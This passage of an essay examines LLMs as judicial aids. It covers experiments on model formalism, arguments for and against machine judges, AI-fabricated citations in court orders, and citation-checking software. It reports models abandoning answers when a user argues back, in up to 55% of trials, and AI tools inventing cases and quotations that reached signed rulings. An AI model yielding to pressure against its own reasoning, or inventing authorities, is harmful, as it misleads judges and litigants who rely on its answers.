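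To distinguish models that stuck to an answer from models that were confused, the researchers had each model decide without any arguments, then gave it one argument for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time, GPT-5.1 17%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. But when the prompt also included the model's earlier answer, as it would in a conversation, Claude changed its answer in 55% of trials. Coan and Surden likewise found that models' answers on constitutional questions were highly sensitive to counterarguments. A judge who argues with a chatbot may take its changed answer as confirmation of the judge's own view.

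Part of the stronger advocate's success came from better legal content, which a judge should respond to. In all eight direct comparisons, the same model won more often as an advocate when it had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. But the effect was small, and seeing those arguments did little to reduce the gap between strong and weak advocates. Presentation may explain much of the remaining gap.

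The study has no matching figure for human judges, though good lawyers presumably win more often in front of them too. The effect of order is easier to criticise, because the order in which the parties' arguments appear is not a valid reason to rule for either side.

### Two experiments on federal judges

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether sympathy affects judges. They gave federal judges 55 minutes to read the briefs and decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers invented versions of the case, randomly varying whether an earlier decision favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic.

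Judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

This striking result comes from a small sample, 32 judges according to the paper's abstract and 31 according to later work, so only about 16 judges decided each defendant's case. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 30 points either way. The lack of a precedent effect has better support, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) also found none among 299 judges from seven countries who decided a similar appeal.

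The experiment also has no correct answer to score the judges against. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. But judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about litigants, including sympathy, as Rachlinski (2015) notes in *Heart Versus Head*.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, used a more ordinary case and defined a correct answer. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim for injuries from a car accident. The claim had links to Kansas and Nebraska, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Their choice could determine whether damages were capped.

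Half the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court and half in a South Dakota one. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a flexible standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened, where both parties lived, and which party was more sympathetic.

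"Correct" here means applying the law that the court's own doctrine points to. This test is fair under Wyoming's rule but more debatable under South Dakota's standard, which gives judges discretion that a judge may have used to reach a different result.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In their 2021 draft, they reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. That tendency could explain much of the result. If the law required a cap in half the versions of the case, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half the time and would not be swayed by either party's character.

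### The same cases given to LLMs

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. Asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule didn't bring its decisions closer to the judges' either.

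They call this formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule alone, without weighing sympathy, fairness or consequences. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), 91 students from elite American law schools also followed the precedent and ignored sympathy when they decided the war crimes appeal.

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the car accident experiment with GPT-5. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges' departures from the correct result included some factual and legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports on a lecture Posner gave in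 April 2026.

GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, but the task was narrow, with one legal issue and two possible answers. Klerman and Spamann chose the issue because the doctrine pointed to one of those answers. Federal judges' law clerks would normally research a technical question like this, so it would be fairer to compare GPT-5 with a judge who has a clerk.

The broadest evidence comes from six experiments in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which collected about 50,000 decisions on short cases where following the law conflicted with a just result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the same cases as laypeople, lawyers and judges. The human participants balanced the law against justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

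This makes the models' formalism seem less fixed than Posner and Saran first thought. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted and they edited, suggests that it is "deeply embedded" in GPT-4o's architecture. But if a different instruction makes a model disregard legal rules entirely, the architecture does not prevent it from departing from them. The models seem to lack a middle position. Telling them to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, made them only somewhat less rigid.

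Katz and Zamir also found that supplying precedents had little effect on the models, while Posner and Saran found a strong effect. The two results are compatible if the models in the six experiments already followed the legal rule almost every time, since precedents could then change few of their decisions.

Ignoring sympathy is also different from reading rules literally. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked people and LLMs whether someone had broken a rule. One example was a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to stop unruly pets from bothering customers. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a customer with a badly behaved monkey violates the purpose but not the wording.

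A rule's wording and its purpose both affected the models' answers, much as they affected people's. This held for new examples written after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published results. A model can therefore be formalist about a defendant's character and still take a rule's purpose into account.

### Less variation, but between whom?

Nunes and colleagues found that models' answers vary less than people's, as did Katz and Zamir. In Nunes and colleagues' first experiment, the typical spread of answers to the same question (the standard deviation) was 1.16 for people, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. However, the comparison is between many people and many runs of one model, and one person answering the same question repeatedly might also vary very little.

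Comparing one model with many judges makes sense if a whole court system would replace the judges' separate views with that model's. If courts used different models, much of the variation could come back. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

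Each model was highly consistent with itself. But if each advised a different judge, the outcome of a case would depend heavily on which judge heard it, the kind of variation machines are supposed to remove.

Model updates cause a similar problem over time. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to rerun the original prompts on its successor to get a valid comparison. A court that wants similar cases to get similar answers over several years would need to keep the same model version, or retest each new one on old cases before switching.

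### Why wording matters when sympathy doesn't

These findings seem to conflict. A model that reaches the same decision for a likeable defendant and an unlikeable one should not change its decision when two paragraphs are swapped. The main explanation is probably that the researchers used different kinds of cases.

A small irrelevant influence can be invisible in an experiment that uses clear cases and obvious in one that uses close cases. As a simplified example, suppose that each part of the prompt raises or lowers a score *s*, and that the plaintiff wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In a clear case with a score of 5, the probability is 99.3%. If a change in wording lowers the score by 0.5, the probability falls only to 98.9%, and hardly any answers change. In a close case with a score of 0, the same change lowers the probability from 50% to 38%.

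Posner and Saran's results don't show that a model would ignore sympathy in a close case, because the war crimes appeal had an easily understandable legal issue and the car accident had a correct answer. Researchers could test this by making one party more sympathetic in the appeals used to test repetition and advocacy, which had divided judges.

Training probably matters as well. Judicial opinions explain results by citing rules and precedents, and almost never by citing sympathy for the defendant, so a model trained on them would learn to give sympathy little weight. But because each opinion presents the arguments in only one order, the model would not learn from them that the order is irrelevant.

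### Kieffaber's case for a machine judge

People debated whether judges should be formalist long before AI. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* defends formalism with a thought experiment in which a new democracy has human legislators write its laws and an LLM called Judge.AI apply them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether something is legal before they do it. The answer is binding, so they will get the same ruling if they do it and are prosecuted.

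Kieffaber addresses textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute rather than what legislators intended. In his view, every good reason for being a textualist rests on predictability. People can read a law before they act, but they can't know what legislators or judges are thinking. If predictability is why the words should bind judges, a system that applies them identically every time and gives the answer in advance is better than any human court.

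One objection is that such a system would violate the separation of powers, or the rule that American federal courts don't give advisory opinions. Kieffaber replies that these safeguards exist because human officials make mistakes and abuse power, so a country with a neutral machine wouldn't need them. Another is that a machine would sometimes reach unjust results. He replies that this is a moral argument against the law, and that a judge who acts on it needs a complete account of what is good, which nobody has produced. He argues that a person has to be either a moralist or a formalist, and that most people who claim to be something in between are not.

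The experiments with judges support his argument more strongly than it requires. If likeable defendants do better and the judges' reasons never mention likeability, the losing party has nothing to appeal. This kind of discretion also favours people who are good at seeming sympathetic, and they aren't necessarily the people a rule treats unfairly.

But his argument assumes that the machine works, and the evidence suggests it might not in close cases. Citizens would describe their plans in their own words, and a prosecutor would describe the same events differently. Judge.AI's rulings would be predictable only if they didn't depend on the description. Its predictability also requires abolishing case law, so courts could no longer distinguish an earlier decision when a new fact matters. And the choice between moralist and formalist leaves out the ordinary position that judges should follow a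 rule except where it clearly defeats its own purpose. The people in Nunes and colleagues' experiment reason roughly this way, and so do the models.

Kieffaber also has a commercial interest in the question. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren promote Arbitrus, an AI system for private arbitration. They state that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

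### Posner's case against

Posner accepts that the models followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but doubts that this makes them better judges. Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided like the law students, whom few people would consider qualified to judge. If experience makes people better at judging, and experienced judges depart from the rules more than students do, then some of those departures may be part of the skill. Legislators can't foresee every case, and experienced judges learn when a rule produces a result nobody wanted.

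His most original argument is what he calls the "paradox of the official story". Published opinions present decisions as the product of formal legal reasoning, but judges also respond to fairness, experience and social pressure. An LLM learns the law mainly from that official story. If judges have always softened harsh rules without admitting it, a model that takes their opinions literally would apply the law more strictly than they have.

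Posner gives two further reasons for keeping human judges. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Courts are also part of a large institution where judges review one another's work and respond to political and social change, and this would be hard to reproduce artificially. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that when a case could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ...".

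Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted a good judge's decisions, because its answers would still come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax.

The weak point in Posner's argument is that the experiments show that judges departed from the law, but not that this made the results fairer. Upholding a conviction more often because the defendant is unlikeable is hard to call wise, especially when the judge gives a different reason. Awarding an injured person full compensation despite a cap is easier to defend, but it could equally be a mistake about which state's law applied. The comparison with students shows only that they and GPT-4o responded to the same factors, not that GPT-4o shares their other limitations.

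### Which disputes suit a formalist

Kieffaber's argument is strongest where people plan around a precise rule and the facts are documented, as with filing deadlines, statutory interest, tax thresholds and fixed-rate benefits. If an appeal deadline is 60 days, a judge who accepts a sympathetic person's appeal on day 61 is unfair to everyone else who missed the deadline and gave up. His argument also fits commercial arbitration, because both companies can choose a strict decision-maker in advance and price the risk into the contract.

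Posner and Saran doubt that strict application of the rules is desirable in many cases. They may be right about the cases that reach appeals courts, which tend to be difficult. Their doubt is less plausible for the far larger number of routine claims that never get that far, though a routine claim can turn out to involve an unusual fact.

Posner's argument is strongest where the law requires judgement. Custody decisions depend on the child's interests, sentencing often depends on the defendant's character, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. In these areas, the features that a formalist would ignore are often legally relevant. His argument also applies to new or close cases, because the evidence suggests that a model's answer in those cases may depend on the wording of the prompt or the skill of the advocates.

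Many disputes raise both technical questions and questions of judgement. In the car accident case, deciding which state's law applies is mostly technical, while setting damages, up to any cap, takes judgement. A judge could use a model for the technical question and decide the amount without it.

A formalist model could also be useful to a judge who isn't a formalist. If the model's answer is that the rule requires a cap and the judge still wants to award full compensation, the judge has to either find a legal reason for doing so or recognise that there isn't one. In the experiments, the judges didn't have to face that choice, and the reasons they gave didn't reveal it to anyone else.

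## Whether people catch the errors before a ruling issues

Most of the uses described so far rely on a person to check the system's work before a judge signs. A court can safely use a tool that makes many errors if checkers catch nearly all of them. To do that, someone must ask them to review the draft, and they need enough time, access to the cited decisions and the case file, and the skill to recognise a misread holding. They also need to distrust the draft enough to look for errors.

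Checking often works, but the public never hears about the fake cases that clerks notice and delete. The incidents below are known because checking failed, so they are useful for understanding how it fails but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Two rulings with errors in them

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as American trial judges often ask the winning side to do. The wife pointed out the fake cases when she appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw the order out in June 2025. A judge who bans AI in chambers can still sign an order containing fake cases if a lawyer drafted it.

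The second case is *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, in which investors sued a drug company. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the suit. On 22 July, the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion. According to Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the errors were statements attributed to the defendants that they deny making, quotations attributed to decisions that do not contain them, and misstated outcomes of cited cases. Checking that each cited case exists would not have exposed these errors.

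Neals withdrew the opinion. In a letter that October, he explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Both his chambers and the law school prohibited this, and he had told his staff about the chambers policy verbally. The ban may have weakened the checking, since a judge who believes that nobody in chambers uses AI has less reason to look for invented quotations.

According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit. Perhaps the errors never affected the result, or perhaps judges rarely change course after they have ruled, and an outsider can't tell which.

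### Judge Wingate's restraining order

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* is a challenge to House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the order's errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and two defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed four quoted phrases to the law that are not in it, including "critical race theory". It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes.

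The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later in a motion asking Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose the motion. On 23 July he replaced the order with a corrected version dated 20 July and removed the original from the docket, the court's public list of filings.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision. Two reporters at the news outlet Mississippi Today searched for the case and could not find it, according to *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025), published on 28 July. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, repeated the finding and gave the full citation, 503 F.2d 422, 426–27, which has every part of a genuine citation, including the pages that supposedly support the point.

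The state asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket so the record would be complete. He refused on 1 August, blaming clerical errors and adding, "No further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Later that month, he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling.

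In October, after Senator Grassley asked for an explanation, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a check with citation software. This early draft had gone through none of them and should never have been docketed.

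That explains the first order but not the second. Wingate issued the corrected version on purpose, after the state's lawyers had warned him of errors, and it still contained the fake case. He did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although the reporters had publicly questioned the case 12 weeks earlier. Perhaps whoever corrected the order fixed only the mistakes the state had listed.

Wingate described two new safeguards. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before he sees it, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is the stronger safeguard against fabrications, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, such as *Cousins*. It is less effective when a draft misdescribes a real case, since someone still has to read the printout. It also would not have caught the wrong parties or the invented phrases attributed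 to the law. A clerk would have to compare the draft with the complaint and the statute to find those. Neither safeguard works if an early draft can still reach the docket without going through them.

### The Fifth Circuit's decision

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, which in August 2026 told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over the case. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that at the hearing the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

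McDuff may well have been right about how Wingate reached his decision. But an appeals court has little besides the written reasons to review. When those reasons cite people who may not exist, the court can't easily tell which of the other reasons the judge considered.

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion, which Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, cited "extraordinarily grave errors". Apart from the fabrications, it found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result. Robinson notes that the court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

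*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. So the teachers and students who sued lost their protection partly because of mistakes in the judge's chambers, though they might have lost the injunction anyway because of the misread precedents.

Smith wrote that his court was "lucky" to have the original order. It had a copy only because the state's lawyers had attached one to a later motion.

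### Who found the errors

| Error | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two fake cases in the Georgia order | The wife | On appeal |
| False quotations and misstated outcomes in *CorMedix* | The company's lawyers | 22 days after the opinion |
| Wrong parties and other errors in the first *Fitch* order | The state's lawyers | 2 days after the order |
| *Cousins* in the corrected *Fitch* order | Two reporters | 5 days after the corrected order |

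Arrington credits the Fifth Circuit panel with finding at oral argument that *Cousins* does not exist, but the reporters had raised the problem 13 months earlier.

None of the people in the table worked for the court that made the error. Apart from the reporters, all were on the losing side, which has the best reason to look for mistakes and usually knows the file well. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* recommends that litigants check every adverse decision for fabrications, since this costs less than an appeal. That is sensible advice for a company with a law firm, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know how to check. The winning party has little reason to report a fake case in the ruling.

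According to the same post, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, said it knows of AI-related incidents only "anecdotally" and does not track them systematically at the national level. Nobody can therefore calculate how often a ruling is issued with such an error.

### Whether people trust a draft too much

In the *Fitch* case, apparently no one reviewed the first draft. It would be more worrying for courts if a judge read an AI draft and still missed the errors. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a judge's thinking, so that later judgements stay close to it.

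The paper's evidence on judges is indirect. It cites an experiment by Spamann and colleagues on judges from seven countries, in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. But precedent had no detectable effect in that experiment, so the comparison reveals little about how much the number mattered. A number suggested for a sentence is also quite different from a draft with reasons that a judge can check.

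John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li studied a court in Shenzhen, China, where, according to Nielsen and colleagues, judges decided the outcome first and then had an LLM justify it. Liu and Li warn that these judges can easily overlook errors because the generated arguments always support what they have already decided. The judges check the draft less carefully because they trust their own conclusions, rather than because they defer to the LLM. This was an observational study of one court, so it doesn't show how many errors get through.

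People can also trust a machine too little. Nielsen and colleagues cite research by Angelova and others in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. Most of the judges would presumably have predicted better if they had followed the tool more often. But a risk score only estimates the chance that someone will reoffend, so its accuracy doesn't show whether judges should trust an AI-drafted opinion.

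None of these studies measured how many errors judges catch in an AI draft. The trial with law students by Schwarcz and colleagues didn't either, because it counted only the hallucinations left in the finished work. To test this directly, researchers could give judges and clerks drafts with planted errors, tell half of them that an AI system wrote the draft and the other half that a colleague did, and count the errors each group finds. A court could run this test on its own staff with closed cases.

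Nielsen and colleagues also hypothesize that judges will turn to LLMs mostly in hard cases, where they are unsure of the answer and more likely to rely on the model's. If so, judges would rely on LLMs most in the cases where the models' answers vary most when a question is repeated or reworded. The survey of federal judges points to more routine uses, such as legal research, but it did not cover how difficult the cases were.

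### What a better interface could do

A chat window usually shows one answer from one model. To check whether the model would answer differently a second time, the user has to open a new chat and paste the question again. Nielsen and colleagues argue that this design encourages uncritical use, and their main example is Judge Newsom's trampoline experiment.

Newsom published his questions and the answers, but not when he asked them. Google had replaced one of his two systems, Bard, with Gemini three months before the decision came out. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated his questions, the replacement changed both the wording of Google's answers and which way they leaned. Newsom mentioned the replacement in his opinion but did not report what the newer model answered. Nielsen and colleagues suggest this may be partly because redoing everything by hand is tedious.

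They recommend tools such as ChainForge, a free program that sends many versions of a question to several models at once and displays the answers together. It saves the questions and answers in a timestamped file, which a judge could publish so that the parties could rerun the experiment. If the answers differed, the judge would know not to rely on any one of them. The authors acknowledge that matching answers prove much less, because models can share a mistake.

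For long documents, they prefer highlighting to summaries. One program they describe keeps the full text and highlights the grammatical core of each sentence. In tests, readers answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately. This would suit a judge with 600 pages of testimony, because the judge could still read any passage the software plays down. They note that researchers have not yet confirmed the benefit on legal work.

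They are less keen on having a chatbot argue both sides, which other scholars recommend, because the judge would still see only one version of each argument, with the same risk of anchoring. This is a fair warning about relying on that method alone, but reading the best argument against a draft surely leaves a judge better placed than reading only the draft.

### Software that checks citations

Software might do some of the checking when people lack the time. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test this, based on five kinds of error they found in real court filings. They took 1,000 excerpts from the pre-ChatGPT appeals briefs they had collected and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 LLM-written descriptions of holdings, only 42 of which were correct. Of the test's 4,499 citations, 1,107 (about 25%) contain an error.

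The models then had to find the errors in 390 of the 1,300 items. They worked as agents, choosing their own searches in CourtListener and on the web, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. The last column shows the share of each kind of error that GPT-5 found.

| Error | How the researchers planted it | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Changed the reference to one that leads nowhere | More than 80% |
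| Mismatched case name | Combined one case's name with another's reference | More than 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the right case | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | Changed the holding (or used an LLM's own mistake) | 83.2% |

The nonexistent citations were easier to spot than real fabrications often are, because the researchers made sure they were false by citing law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". *Cousins*, by contrast, was supposedly in the Federal Reporter, which every American lawyer knows. The test also covers only case citations, so a program could score 100% and still miss the 11 wrong plaintiffs in Wingate's order.

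Liu and colleagues report two main scores. Recall is the share of the errors that the system found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were right. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, with search | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
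| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 with search found about five in six of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A few of the apparent false alarms were useful, because the agents found more than ten typing errors that the lawyers had made in the original briefs.

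### Why false alarms increase when errors are rare

These precision figures apply to a collection in which a quarter of the citations are wrong. Most briefs are presumably much better than that, and precision falls as errors become rarer. If *b* is the share of citations with an error, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of valid citations that the system wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

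With GPT-5's scores and *b* = 0.246, *f* is about 0.40. For Claude Code, it is about 0.06. Both estimates are rough because they treat each warning as one citation and assume the test items had the same share of errors as the whole collection. The table applies these estimates to a brief with 100 citations.

| Errors in 100 citations | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
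|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 30 | 41% | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| 5 | 4 | 38 | 10% | 3 | 6 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.6 | 6 | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations and five errors, a clerk using GPT-5 would look up about 42 citations to find four of the errors. With Claude Code, the clerk would look up nine and find three. Either is less work than checking all 100. But about nine in ten of GPT-5's warnings would be false, and a clerk who notices this may stop taking them seriously and miss the real errors it flags.

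A court could avoid many of these false alarms by using an ordinary database search, rather than an LLM, to check whether a case exists and whether its name matches its number. The LLM would then check only quotations and holdings, which someone would otherwise have to check by reading the decision.

### The cost of checking and access to case law

Liu and colleagues found a brief with more than 1,000 citations. A clerk who spent a minute on each would need almost 17 hours just to confirm that the cases exist. Lawyers caught with fake citations have blamed lack of time. AI may add to the burden, because cheaper drafting will probably lead to more filings.

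Automated checking also takes many steps. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which accounted for more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined. It often wasted steps by repeating a search that had already failed. Newer models will probably search more efficiently.

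However, better models can't find text that isn't available. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener has gaps, and it doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why they did poorly on citations to the wrong page. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have them.

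Gaps in the database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, apparently treating a missing case as a fake one. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the rest through other searches.

Federal judges have Westlaw, so gaps in free databases matter less to them than to the people who might catch their mistakes afterwards. A self-represented litigant who can't find a case on CourtListener can't tell whether the judge cited a fake case or the database is incomplete. Checking is much easier in Canada, where law societies fund CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

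## Duties and penalties for lawyers and litigants

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its citations, however hard they are to check. In American federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs, files or later defends a document certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and believe that existing law, or a serious case for changing it, supports the document's arguments. The rule covers self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. Judges can punish a breach, but only as much as is needed to deter others from repeating it.

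In England, the duty comes from the professional codes and the courts' power to regulate the lawyers who appear before them. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and solicitors may put forward only arguments that are properly arguable.

### How *Mata v. Avianca* applied Rule 11

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers replied with cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023) saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". A fake opinion is not existing law and can't support an argument for changing the law, so relying on one breaches Rule 11.

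Mata's lawyers made their situation much worse after filing a document that cited fake decisions. One lawyer had written it, and a colleague had signed it after reading it only for style. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. When the judge ordered copies, the colleague asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on vacation, and then submitted excerpts of the fake decisions. The lawyer who wrote the filing had already looked for one of them, *Varghese*, and failed to find it. The two lawyers did not admit using ChatGPT until ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers listed the missing decisions.

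Judge Castel found that two lawyers who had defended ChatGPT's fake cases acted in bad faith. He wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whom the fake opinions named as an author, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

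The finding of bad faith was legally necessary because judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, must find bad faith when they impose Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative. If the opponent asks for sanctions instead, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the document, and after that an unreasonable argument is enough for sanctions.

### Four separate duties

Court rules and rulings about AI often combine four duties:

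1. Verification: check that every authority exists and supports the claim, using a source other than the AI tool.
2. Disclosure: tell the court or the client that AI helped with the work.
3. Competence: know how the tool works and where it tends to fail.
4. Supervision: make sure that work done by other people gets the same checks.

A lawyer can meet one of these duties and breach the others. For example, a lawyer who discloses that ChatGPT wrote the brief but checks nothing has met only the duty to disclose. Only verification directly keeps fake cases out of court. Competence and supervision make verification more likely, and disclosure warns other people that they may need to check the brief themselves.

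In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) set out English lawyers' duty to verify AI research. They must check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments or a reputable publisher's database, before using it to advise a client or argue in court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. Sharp also required heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that everyone under them understands these obligations, and the court can ask in future cases of this kind whether they have done so.

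### Penalties from *Ayinde* to *Withers*

Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness claim. His barrister wrote that the Housing Act "requires" councils to do this, although the Act uses only the word "may". The barrister also cited five cases that do not exist, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). Ayinde's solicitors dismissed these as "minor citation errors". The first judge could not determine whether AI was responsible, but made the legal team pay wasted costs (the expense their conduct had caused the other side) and referred them to their regulators.

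The barrister denied using AI. The court thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and signed an untrue denial (Carson McDowell (2025)). Both would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. But Sharp and a second judge decided not to start contempt proceedings against her or a solicitor in another case, who had relied on his client's research, which included 18 fake cases (New Law Journal (2025)).

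In England, a lawyer who gives a court false material is in contempt only if they knew it was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness alone is not enough. But Sharp warned that public criticism would rarely be a sufficient penalty by itself, and that a court that receives false citations will probably refer the lawyer to a regulator.

The brief in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) contained only real authorities. John Farris was appealing a sentence that had been increased because he led others in drug trafficking. A staff member of his publicly funded lawyer uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and the lawyer worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them. An earlier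 decision, *Washington*, was also wrongly described as reversing a sentence increase that it had upheld.

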